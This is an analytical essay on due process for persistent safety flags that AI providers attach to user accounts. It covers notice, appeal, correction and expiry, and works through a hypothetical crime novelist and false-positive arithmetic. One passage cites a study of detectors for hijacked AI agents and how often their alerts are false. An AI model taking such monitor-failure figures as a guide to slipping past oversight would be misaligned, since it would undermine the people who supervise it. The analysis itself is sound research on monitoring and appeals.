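# Due process for persistent user-level flags in AI assistants with memory

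## What is a persistent user-level flag, and what does due process mean for one?

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, now carry some information about a user from one conversation to the next. Some of it, such as the user's job, diet or preferred programming language, makes answers more useful. Other information marks the user as a possible danger, a suspected minor or a rule-breaker, and changes what the assistant will do for them afterwards.

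A *persistent user-level flag* is a mark, score or note that a provider attaches to a user's account and that affects how the assistant handles later conversations. The term excludes a refusal that ends with the conversation that prompted it, which isn't persistent, and a label on one message, which isn't user-level. It also excludes a record that no system consults, because nothing happens to the user as a result.

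Due process is the legal term for fair procedure when an authority takes something away from a person. It mainly requires notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Courts developed it for government decisions, so applying it to a private company's chatbot needs some justification.

### From a message to a consequence

Flagging a user starts with a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories such as violence or self-harm and often scores their severity. At this stage, the label applies only to the message.

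Adding up the labels on a person's messages turns them into a judgment about that person. Microsoft sells a tool that does this for businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) explains that the system computes a score for each user as a weighted combination of the labels from every harm category and every detection method. It then lists as abusive either all users above a threshold or the N users with the highest scores. A threshold can leave the list empty, whereas a top-N list always includes someone, however mild the worst behavior was. Microsoft scales the score from 0 to 1 and advises its customers to check it against other signals before they slow down or suspend anyone.

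The provider then stores the result as a number or as text. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain after the chat is deleted. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced *safety summaries*, which are short, time-limited notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier safety-relevant conversations. These notes provide context because a request can look harmless alone but alarming next to what the same person wrote earlier. In OpenAI's internal tests across multiple conversations, the updates that included these summaries improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

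The stored result takes effect in a later conversation. The assistant may withhold details, try to calm the user or suggest a safer alternative. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to repeat violators, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. A provider can also run an *account-level check*, which applies extra screening or restrictions to all of an account's requests because of the account's recent activity. In June 2026, OpenAI described a check in which a series of risky biology or cybersecurity requests could trigger screening of everything the account sent to certain models, whatever the subject. That passage is missing from the July text of OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. In the most severe cases, the provider blocks the user altogether.

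### Personalization memory and the safety record

*Personalization memory* is what an assistant stores about a user to tailor its answers. The *safety record* is what the provider keeps about a user, separately from that memory, for safety or enforcement. Both may draw on the same conversations, and a user could easily think they are the same.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how users can review, correct or delete what the assistant remembers, or turn memory off. Turning memory off does not stop what the company calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. Those uses can extend to temporary chats, which neither create nor update memories. A user who has emptied the memory page may therefore wrongly believe that the assistant starts afresh.

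### An invented case: the crime novelist

Suppose a novelist is writing a murder mystery. Over one week she asks an assistant which plant poison a doctor might mistake for heart failure, how long the victim would stay on his feet, and whether a pathologist would find any trace. She doesn't think to mention the book. A classifier scores several of the messages as high risk, and a second model writes a note for her account: "User asked repeatedly about poisons that resemble natural death and about avoiding detection. Possible intent to harm another person." Three weeks later her father takes his heart tablets twice by mistake, and she asks whether the dose is dangerous. With the note in its context, the assistant declines to discuss doses and gives her the number of a crisis line.

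The first sentence of the note matches the transcript, but the second is a false inference about her. She is a *false positive*, someone who has a flag but lacks the property it is meant to detect. The word "possible" makes her position harder, because almost no evidence could rule out a possibility. Deleting the second sentence might not help much, because a model that sees only the first may well draw the same inference again.

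This gap between the words and the person limits what accuracy figures can show. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI rated its safety summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality and 4.93 for safety relevance. The novelist's note could score well on both, and neither score measures how many of the people in the notes meant harm.

Human review narrows the gap somewhat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence in fiction, and that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Trained staff therefore assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. A reviewer would probably judge the novelist's questions better than the classifier would, but the transcript doesn't mention the book that explains them, so only she can supply that fact. A poisoner can also claim to be writing a novel, so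 her answer will count only if she can back it with something a reviewer can check, such as a contract, a draft or her earlier books.

An unverified complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, describes a similar case. A recruiter for cybersecurity jobs reports losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security roles. The recruiter appealed, received a form reply, and doubts that a person read the appeal.

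### The elements of due process

Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case about disability benefits, Powell (1976) quoted an earlier justice's description of the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it." According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, part of an annotated text of the Constitution, the rules protect people from mistaken or unjustified losses, not from loss itself. Under due process for flags, a provider could therefore still restrict a user who really is dangerous.

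*Notice* means telling a user that a flag exists or has affected them. It has to include enough detail for the user to act on. If the novelist sees only "I can't help with that", she learns that one request failed but nothing about the note behind it. A *statement of reasons* also sets out the decision, the facts behind it and the rule applied. Hers would cite the poison questions and the policy on violence, so she could see at once what was missing.

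The user must have a chance to answer "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", as the courts put it. For the novelist, that means a channel that accepts an explanation and evidence, which a thumbs-down button does not. The decision-maker must also be impartial, with no stake in the original finding. Rerunning the same classifier on the same messages would most likely return the same score. Under American law, though, an agency does not breach due process merely by both investigating and judging a case. Finally, the result must be timely, because a reversal six months later doesn't help someone with a question about tonight's tablets.

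A fuller version of due process appears in a well-known list that Judge Henry Friendly drew up in 1975, which Ballotpedia reproduces. It includes the rights to call witnesses, to cross-examine opposing witnesses and to have a lawyer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required something close to a trial before a state could cut off welfare payments. Nobody could run a trial for every flag on a chatbot account, which raises the question of how much procedure a given decision deserves.

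### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his case and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, giving its reasons and inviting further evidence. He disputed the finding in writing, but the Social Security Administration sided with the agency and stopped the payments. Eldridge sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him after two lower courts had agreed with him.

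Powell told courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that more procedure would cost.

Roughly, a safeguard is worth adding when the harm from the errors it would prevent outweighs the burden of providing it. But Powell wrote that more was at issue than an ad hoc weighing of budgets against claimants' interests.

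Eldridge's interest was substantial, since the wait for a final decision ran to more than a year. But disability benefits were not based on financial need, and a claimant who won received back pay. Powell reasoned that the risk of error was lower than in welfare cases like *Goldberg*, which more often depended on whether a person was telling the truth. Most disability cases depended on specialists' medical reports, which a reader can judge on paper. He added that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

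Eldridge's supporters pointed to the *overturn rate*, the share of appeals that end with the original decision reversed. The rate was 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions, but only 3.3% when calculated on the broadest base the parties proposed. Powell treated such figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority had underrated the harm. After the payments stopped, the bank foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, their furniture was repossessed, and the family slept in one bed.

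Eldridge lost his case, but he still had protections that the novelist has not had: reasons in advance, a summary of the evidence, access to his file, a chance to reply, and the right to a later hearing and then to go to court.

The test gives a mixed answer for the novelist. One over-cautious reply usually does her little harm, because she can ring a pharmacist. A note that affects months of conversations does more, and she can't get anything like back pay for the answers she never received. The risk of error also looks higher than in Eldridge's case, because the note concerns her intent, which is closer to the credibility questions in *Goldberg* than to medical evidence such as an X-ray. But human review would be expensive for a service with so many users, and notifying users could teach a real poisoner what to avoid. Powell's test is built around typical cases, so much depends on who else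 gets such notes. If most are writers, nurses and worried parents, the test favors more procedure. If most mean harm, the novelist is a rare exception, and the case for more procedure is weaker.

### Private companies and four rights

None of this binds OpenAI or Anthropic as constitutional law, because due process under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments constrains governments. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private utility had cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, in a dispute over unpaid bills. She argued that she was entitled to notice, a hearing and an opportunity to pay. Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found that heavy regulation and a partial monopoly did not turn the company's decision into an act of the state, so the Court did not decide what procedure she was due. An AI company usually has neither a monopoly nor a utility's duty to serve,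 so the argument for treating its decisions as acts of the state is weaker still. The answer could differ if a government compelled the flag or ran the assistant itself.

For private assistants, then, due process depends on what legislatures should require and what companies should adopt as policy, with the court cases as guides to design. Such borrowing has precedent. Yeazell (1986) observed in *Fair Hearing* that the ideal of a fair hearing had already spread to many areas of life where the Constitution does not demand it. English courts long ago applied the right to a hearing to clubs and trade associations.

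The closest precedent for a code on flags is a set of rules that an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed in 1973 for any organization that keeps automated records about people. The committee urged private organizations to adopt the rules without waiting for a statute. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, contains early versions of four rights that a flagged user might claim: disclosure, contestability, correction and expiry.

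Disclosure covers both notice and the statement of reasons. The committee started from the view that no system of personal records should exist in secret, and that people should be able to find out what their record contains and how the organization uses it.

*Contestability* is a user's ability to challenge a flag before someone with the power to remove it. The committee wanted people to be able to contest a record's accuracy, completeness and pertinence, and the need to keep it at all. The last two grounds would matter most to the novelist, because her note is accurate about her words but gives a reader almost no information about her.

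Correction changes what the record contains. Data protection law calls this *rectification*, and it applies to personal data that are inaccurate or incomplete. The novelist needs it to cover incomplete data because the first sentence of her record is accurate but omits that her questions were research for a book. If the organization refused a change, the committee would have required it to attach the person's account to any later disclosure of the disputed data.

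*Expiry* is the point at which a flag stops having effect, which can come before the provider deletes the underlying data. Anthropic lifts its more sensitive filters after a period with few or no violations, but it may keep the classification scores for years longer. The HEW committee asked organizations to clear data from their computer files once it was "no longer timely". Expiry is the only one of the four rights that helps a user who never learns about the flag.

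## What flags do AI assistants keep today, and what can users do about them?

The novelist's safety note is one of the flags that users can do least about. Most of the other flags that OpenAI and Anthropic document at least trigger a message to the user, and users can appeal the harshest, account bans, through a form. Both companies describe these systems mainly in help articles, which change so quickly that a description from June may be out of date in July.

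### Safety summaries

OpenAI limits safety summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to other people, though it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how long the model should consider it, and how much earlier context is relevant.

In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention notifying users that a note about them exists, letting them read it or giving them a way to dispute it. It also doesn't specify how long the "limited time" that a note lasts is. The company tested whether the notes spoil ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them. This result is reassuring for most people but is weak evidence about the novelist, because an average over everyday chats would barely change if the notes made answers worse for only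 a few users.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced another limit that depends on earlier conversations. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a summary of the company's post. OpenAI did not define those signs. It is also unclear whether safety summaries or a separate system carries them from one chat to the next.

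The same post added two steps that users can see. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The response can escalate from guarded answers to ended chats, then to a pause and perhaps a ban. Guarded answers are the easiest step to miss, and an explanation would help most at that stage. If the novelist knew she was getting them, she could mention her book before OpenAI paused her account.

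### What users can edit and what they can't

ChatGPT users have a good deal of control over personalization memory. As of October 2026, they can read a summary of what the assistant remembers, type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct only that. They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers. Some answers come with a list of the past chats, files or emails that contributed to them, and users can mark a source as irrelevant where that control is available.

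These tools have gaps that limit how thoroughly users can correct what ChatGPT remembers. The summary can leave out details, and the list of sources may not include every factor behind an answer. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a fact but leaves the original chat or file in place. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. For safety summaries, however, OpenAI describes no way to make corrections.

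The novelist could try to put the safety note about poison in context by telling ChatGPT to remember that she writes crime fiction. The model might then receive both the note and this explanation. But she couldn't count on this working, because OpenAI doesn't say how the model weighs a remembered fact against a safety note, and a poisoner could save the same sentence.

Temporary chats could make her position worse. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" option that ignores memories and custom instructions, though safety features may still draw on earlier conversations. If she chose this option, the most private setting, ChatGPT would ignore the memories that explain her questions but could still use the note.

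### Account-level checks

In June 2026, OpenAI said a request might go through an additional safety check if the request or its answer looked risky, or if the account had recently sent many biology or cybersecurity requests that automated systems rated as potentially risky. Many such requests could lead to an account-level check, which covered every request to two of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. A cybersecurity researcher might therefore wait longer even for an unrelated answer, such as a recipe. OpenAI also planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so activity in one could slow down the other.

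The message users saw could mislead them. Some older versions of the software referred to "multiple flags" on the user's conversations, which at least showed that the problem was the account's history. The newer wording began "This request requires additional safety checks", so someone who had asked for a recipe would reasonably conclude that the recipe was the problem. OpenAI says in the help article that such a message does not by itself mean the user has broken its rules.

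The user could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that didn't use these checks. This avoided the delay but didn't remove the flag. A thumbs-down on the answer wouldn't immediately remove it either, though OpenAI used such feedback to improve its systems. If the checks repeatedly blocked clearly harmless or authorized requests, the user could write to OpenAI support with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

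Otherwise the user had to wait for the check to end, which happened once a temporary period had passed and recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria. The company gave no fixed duration because new activity that looked risky could extend the period. This arrangement suits a person who briefly strayed into a sensitive subject much better than it suits a penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to attack their own systems, because her ordinary work could keep renewing the flag.

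In July, OpenAI removed the passage on account-level checks, including the details of their duration and extension and the warning that feedback doesn't immediately lift them. The July text still covers extra checks on requests but doesn't indicate whether the account-level checks have ended. As a result, a user with an unexplained delay in August had less information about its possible cause than a user in June.

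### Flags on people who use other companies' apps

OpenAI can also flag people who have never opened an account with it. Many businesses build apps that send their customers' requests to OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. OpenAI recommends that these businesses include a *safety identifier* with each request, a stable code for the person using the app. The business can produce the code by hashing the person's email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the address.

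The identifier lets OpenAI act against a single customer who misuses a model. Without it, the company may have to act against the whole business, which would affect everyone else on the app. But the identifier also makes it possible to build up a history for a person whom OpenAI can't name or contact.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes two consequences for people whose requests about biology or chemistry look suspicious. OpenAI may hold back an answer until an additional check has finished. If it is highly confident that a person has violated its policies, it blocks that person's identifier from its models, and it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". OpenAI also asks businesses to stop blocked customers from opening new accounts. If a study app sends a chemistry student's questions to OpenAI and a classifier mistakes them for weapons research, OpenAI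 could block the student's identifier. The app would receive an error, the student would learn only what the app's makers chose to pass on, and OpenAI currently couldn't reverse the block even if the makers convinced it that the student was harmless.

The cybersecurity rules are more lenient. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026, users whose suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the models that OpenAI considers most capable of hacking. The company sends warnings and has a person review the case before restricting an individual user. The restriction lasts seven days, and anyone who needs access sooner can contact support. OpenAI admits that the thresholds may catch legitimate security work because it is still calibrating them. Biology may justify a stricter threshold for blocking someone, but that would not explain why a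 mistaken block should be irreversible.

### Rerouting and Trusted Access

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain the stronger model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that individuals entered by verifying their identity. They could also report a false positive through a feedback command.

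OpenAI began rerouting requests before most of its products notified users. When OpenAI wrote that description, only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about the switch, and the company expected to add one to its other products within days. API customers could check their request logs to see which model had responded. Other users might have noticed only that the answers were worse.

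Identity verification is an odd remedy for a false positive, because it doesn't settle whether the flag was wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) concedes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone repairing it or someone about to attack it. Checking a passport doesn't show which is true, though it makes the user easier to hold responsible and probably deters people who plan to commit crimes under their own names. But an honest user who preferred anonymity had to give it up because of a classifier's mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that the program wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. Its June article on GPT-5.6 still described an account-level check.

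The program was later renamed Daybreak. As of August 2026, OpenAI doesn't let people who fail verification retry or appeal, and support staff can't override the result or give more detail about the reasons for it. Approved users may still run into blocks and refusals, because approval removes only some of the safeguards.

OpenAI also withdrew access from some individual users after it fixed a technical problem in its verification process. The company apologized, called the problem its error and emailed instructions for verifying again. It would judge those applications under its current requirements and did not guarantee renewed access. Some of these users may have been approved wrongly the first time, though OpenAI didn't say. Anyone who had been approved correctly had to verify again because of OpenAI's mistake.

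### Age prediction

Users flagged as possible minors have clearer rights than users flagged as possible hackers. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. A model estimates whether an account's owner is under 18 from signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day the person is active, the account's age and the person's stated age. The estimate can override the birth date the user gave at registration. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company uses the more protective settings when it lacks confidence or information, so by design some adults will be given those settings too.

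An account that the model places in the teen experience stays active but loses access to some content, including graphic violence and romantic or violent role play. Constantin reports that OpenAI expanded the restrictions in October to deny teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent. An adult locksmith misclassified as a teenager could lose help with his job.

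As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users receive an email and an in-app prompt if a new prediction moves them out of the adult experience. Their account settings also show their current age category, so they can check it without waiting for a refusal. OpenAI's description of safety summaries mentions no comparable settings page.

He can correct the category through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages for OpenAI. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. If the check confirms that he is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so a later model can't make the same mistake about him. People can also email OpenAI to object to its use of their data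 for age prediction.

This route works well largely because an outsider can check a user's age. No selfie or similar test could verify that the novelist's intent is harmless. OpenAI could still apply part of the design to her case by showing her the category it has assigned to her, notifying her when it changes, and recording that a person has already settled the question.

An adult who won't show a face or an ID to Persona may have to stay in the teen experience. In January OpenAI promised that users it had wrongly placed there would always have a fast and simple way out. By November it had narrowed that promise. Adults an updated prediction had moved could verify at any time, but others had to check whether verification was available for their account. OpenAI was also dealing with a bug that showed the option on phones to people who couldn't use it.

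Age verification is compulsory in Italy. OpenAI stated in June 2026 that customers there had 60 days to complete it, after which the company would disable their accounts until they did. In most other cases, an adult who ignores a wrong age prediction keeps a restricted account.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

Formal sanctions have the most developed procedures. As of November 2026, OpenAI offers a review of warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent bans. The email announcing the decision should contain the reason, the next steps and an appeal link. People who have been warned or permanently banned but can't open the email can use a separate form, and those who never received an email can contact support. Someone with two sanctions must use the link for the decision they want reviewed.

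A warning restricts nothing at first, but it counts as a persistent user-level flag because further violations can then lead to restrictions or account closure. OpenAI does not say when an old warning stops counting.

OpenAI's promises about notice vary in strength. Its November article assumes that users will have received a reason. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, says only that the company "may notify" people with details and reasons. It also says that OpenAI may reassess a decision in light of new information and will reverse it if the appeal succeeds.

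The reasons may not contain much detail. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, one person replied that an ordinary web-development project may have set off an automated detector, and that details about the detection may not always be available. It is unclear whether that person works for OpenAI, so the reply is weak evidence of policy. But a user who learns only the category "cyber abuse" has to guess which of many conversations to explain.

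Bans also come before any chance to respond, whereas Eldridge could answer before his payments stopped. When OpenAI finds an offense that justifies a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately, and it may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Speed makes sense when someone is planning an attack but less sense for a recruiter with a folder of résumés, and the quality of the later appeal matters more in cases like the recruiter's.

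OpenAI invites users who appeal a warning or account closure to supply relevant information about their activity and say why they think it made a mistake. If OpenAI banned the novelist, she could describe her book and offer to send the contract. She would not have this opportunity if OpenAI only kept a safety summary about her and made its answers more guarded.

Appeals can still go badly. In another forum thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user complains of an automated rejection and asks for at least a copy of years of work. A reply recommends a second appeal but can't say how long it would take, and the user answers that the system won't accept one. The user's claims are unverified, and a single thread can't show how common the problem is.

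Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about banned users' access to their data. Banned users can still log in to Claude's website to fill out an appeal form, delete their account and, on consumer plans, export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI's article on account closures doesn't mention an export. An export can help with an appeal, because a user who can reread their conversations has a better chance of finding the one that led to the ban.

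The reasons Anthropic lists for bans include repeated policy violations, registration from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms. Its Safeguards team handles appeals, and in November 2026 it was taking longer than usual to reply. Users who want to dispute a warning, rather than a ban, have to send an email. Warnings to API customers depend on violations across the entire account, so a business may receive one because of a customer it has never dealt with individually. When Anthropic pauses an organization over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing sees a notice and can request a review.

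In its article, Anthropic doesn't promise a statement of reasons or a deadline for a decision. The article also doesn't cover the company's more sensitive filters for repeat violators, so users may not be able to contest those filters through the appeal form.

### How long records last and how long flags have effect

Anthropic's more sensitive filters can lapse years before the company deletes its classification scores, whereas OpenAI's block on a safety identifier can outlast nearly all of the information it was based on. OpenAI needs only the hashed code and a record of the block to keep blocking the student, even if nobody can read the questions that led to it anymore.

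As of July 2026, Anthropic ordinarily deletes a consumer chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. An automated flag alone allows Anthropic to keep the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven, so a false positive can stay on file as long as a real violation. Anthropic doesn't say whether a successful appeal shortens these limits.

Objecting can itself create a record. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback, including a thumbs-down, for five years. A user who clicks the button to protest a mistaken refusal may therefore cause the company to keep a conversation she wants deleted for longer.

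OpenAI's standard retention period is shorter, but its exception is less definite. *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days unless it must keep them longer for security or legal reasons, or has already separated them from the account. It sets no upper limit on the exception, whereas Anthropic tells users that a flagged chat may be kept for two years. OpenAI gives no time limit for safety summaries. Its experts advised on how long the model should consider the earlier context, but that period may not determine when the summary is deleted.

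OpenAI offers approved business customers a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep the content of their requests as it ordinarily would. This protects confidentiality but makes it harder to notice abuse that develops over many requests. OpenAI has previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to address that. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage protected by the customer's keys, and automated systems analyze it for patterns of serious abuse. OpenAI then discards the data and keeps only narrowly defined signals about any abuse detected.

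Anthropic limits how long it keeps flagged consumer chats and their safety scores, while OpenAI's preview for business customers limits what it keeps at all. These are different products, so the comparison doesn't show which company is more protective overall. Both approaches can leave a provider with a safety judgment but no conversation to check it against. Anthropic may keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff would have a signal about content they were never able to read.

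Deleting conversations protects privacy but makes flags harder to contest. A reviewer can't reread a deleted conversation to see whether the classifier misunderstood it, and the user may no longer have a copy. Business customers can dispute a signal more easily if they keep the content themselves and can show it to OpenAI. For an ordinary user, the simplest solution would be for the score to lose its effect no later than the day the provider deletes the conversation.

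### The systems against the four rights

"None described" in the table means the company's article or announcement about the system doesn't mention the right. Staff might still grant it in practice. The dates show which version of the article or announcement each row is based on.

| System | Disclosure | Contestability | Correction | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summaries, OpenAI, May 2026 | None described | None described | None described | "Limited time", with no figure |
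| Account-level checks, OpenAI, June 2026; absent from the July text | Message about extra checks, which may not reveal that the account's history is the cause | Support, for repeated blocks; feedback does not immediately lift the check | None described | Temporary, but new activity can extend it |
| Blocked safety identifiers, OpenAI, June 2026 | Error sent to the app's developer | None: OpenAI cannot unblock an individual | None described | None described |
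| Cybersecurity limits in the API, OpenAI, November 2026 | Error sent to the developer; warnings before limits on an individual user | Support | Early return of access is possible | Seven days |
| Rerouting to a weaker model, OpenAI, May 2026 | Request logs and a message in the command-line tool, with other products to follow | Feedback command for false positives | Identity verification restores access without deciding whether the flag was wrong | None described |
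| Failed Daybreak verification, OpenAI, August 2026 | Notice of the result; support gives no further reasons | No appeal | No retry | None described |
| Age prediction, OpenAI, November 2026 | Email and prompt when an adult account changes; category visible in settings | Selfie or ID check where available; objection by email | A verified age replaces the prediction and stops new ones | Ends when verification or a new prediction shows an adult, or at a verified 18th birthday |
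| Warnings, suspensions and closures, OpenAI, November 2026 | Email with the reason and next steps | Appeal link for all three | Reversal if the appeal succeeds | Suspensions are temporary; closures are permanent; no period given for warnings |
| Warnings and bans, Anthropic, November 2026 | Warning to the user; a banned user sees the restriction after logging in | Email for warnings; form for bans | Safeguards team can investigate; no separate right to correct the record described | None described |

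## How often are flags wrong, and who bears the errors?

The totals that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on their transparency pages don't show how often their flags are wrong. Simple arithmetic suggests that flags meant to detect something rare will produce many mistakes.

### Why most flags for rare dangers are false

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 dangerous users and 99,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the users it flags are dangerous.

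These numbers are hypothetical, but they describe a reasonably good detector. A company could truthfully advertise that the detector doesn't flag 99.9% of harmless users, yet a flagged user would still have about an eleven in twelve chance of being harmless.

The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of users who are dangerous, t is the share of dangerous users the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless users it flags. Precision depends heavily on p. The same detector would be right about 47% of the people it flagged if 1 in 1,000 users were dangerous, but fewer than 1% if 1 in 100,000 were. A provider can't easily estimate p, because it can count the people it flags but not the dangerous people it misses.

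*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in a related task, spotting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Given a random attack and a random harmless case, one detector would score the attack higher about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

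Precision depended as much on the kind of harmless case as on the rarity of attacks. With attacks at the same 2%, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. The crime novelist is one of the hard cases, so a provider that tests its detector mainly on recipes and homework will underestimate how often it flags people like her.

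### What a second look adds

Human review can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If a reviewer examines all 109,000 flagged accounts, confirms 90% of the dangerous users and clears 90% of the harmless ones, the provider keeps flags on 8,100 dangerous people and 9,999 harmless ones. About 45% of the remaining flags are then correct, but the reviewer has also cleared 900 dangerous people.

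At ten minutes per account, the review would take about 18,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. That is a modest expense for a company with 100 million users. Cost is therefore a much weaker objection to reviewing serious flags than to reviewing every message a classifier labels.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. A reviewer who sees only the novelist's poison questions may be misled in the same way as the detector. If reviewers upheld half of the false flags instead of a tenth, only 14% of the remaining flags would be correct.

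| Check | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| Detector, then a reviewer who upholds a tenth of its false flags | 8,100 | 9,999 | 45% |
| Detector, then a reviewer who upholds half of its false flags | 8,100 | 49,995 | 14% |

A second automated signal can serve the same purpose as the reviewer, but only if it uses new information, so running another classifier on the same text may add little. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave a standard hate-speech test to four language models from different families. All four got the same item wrong 9.5 times more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of an individual, which the models tended to count as hate speech and the test did not. A provider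 that took the models' agreement as confirmation would have treated a shared error as four independent judgments.

The novelist's publishing contract would be a better second signal, because it doesn't come from the conversation that misled the classifier.

### What a score of 4.34 out of 5 hides

OpenAI concluded that its safety summaries were generally accurate, based on average scores of 4.34 for factuality and 4.93 for safety relevance. It didn't say how the individual scores were distributed or how many summaries contained a serious error.

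Very different distributions can produce the same average. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, so none was badly wrong. It could also mean that 83.5% scored 5 and 16.5% scored 1. About one note in six would then be useless or harmful, and the people described in those notes would bear all the harm.

The relevance score leaves much less room for bad results, since at most about 2% of the notes could have scored 1. The notes therefore seem more reliably on topic than true. This is a concern for a safety record, because a false statement about violence does more damage than a false statement about someone's favorite food.

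OpenAI has reported gains in safe responses, but it measured them in conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The tests therefore included few or no harmless users, so the results don't show how often the model misjudges such users.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026) uses synthetic data to test whether AI models can spot employees who threaten their own company. Two models tied with an F1 score of 0.80, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. Yet one model escalated three people for investigation and the other escalated 41. An employer who looked only at the F1 score would have had no reason to prefer the model that escalated fewer people.

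### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes counts of its bans. The table combines its February 2025 figures with those in its August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
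| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose almost eightfold while reversals rose about 25-fold, so the overturn rate roughly tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Its enforcement may have become less accurate as it expanded, but its reviewers may also have become more willing to admit mistakes.

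Comparisons across the whole series are difficult because Anthropic's stated grounds for bans changed. In both 2025 updates, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. From January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. That change can't by itself explain the latest jump, because Anthropic listed the same grounds for the last two periods, although the mix of bans within those grounds could have shifted.

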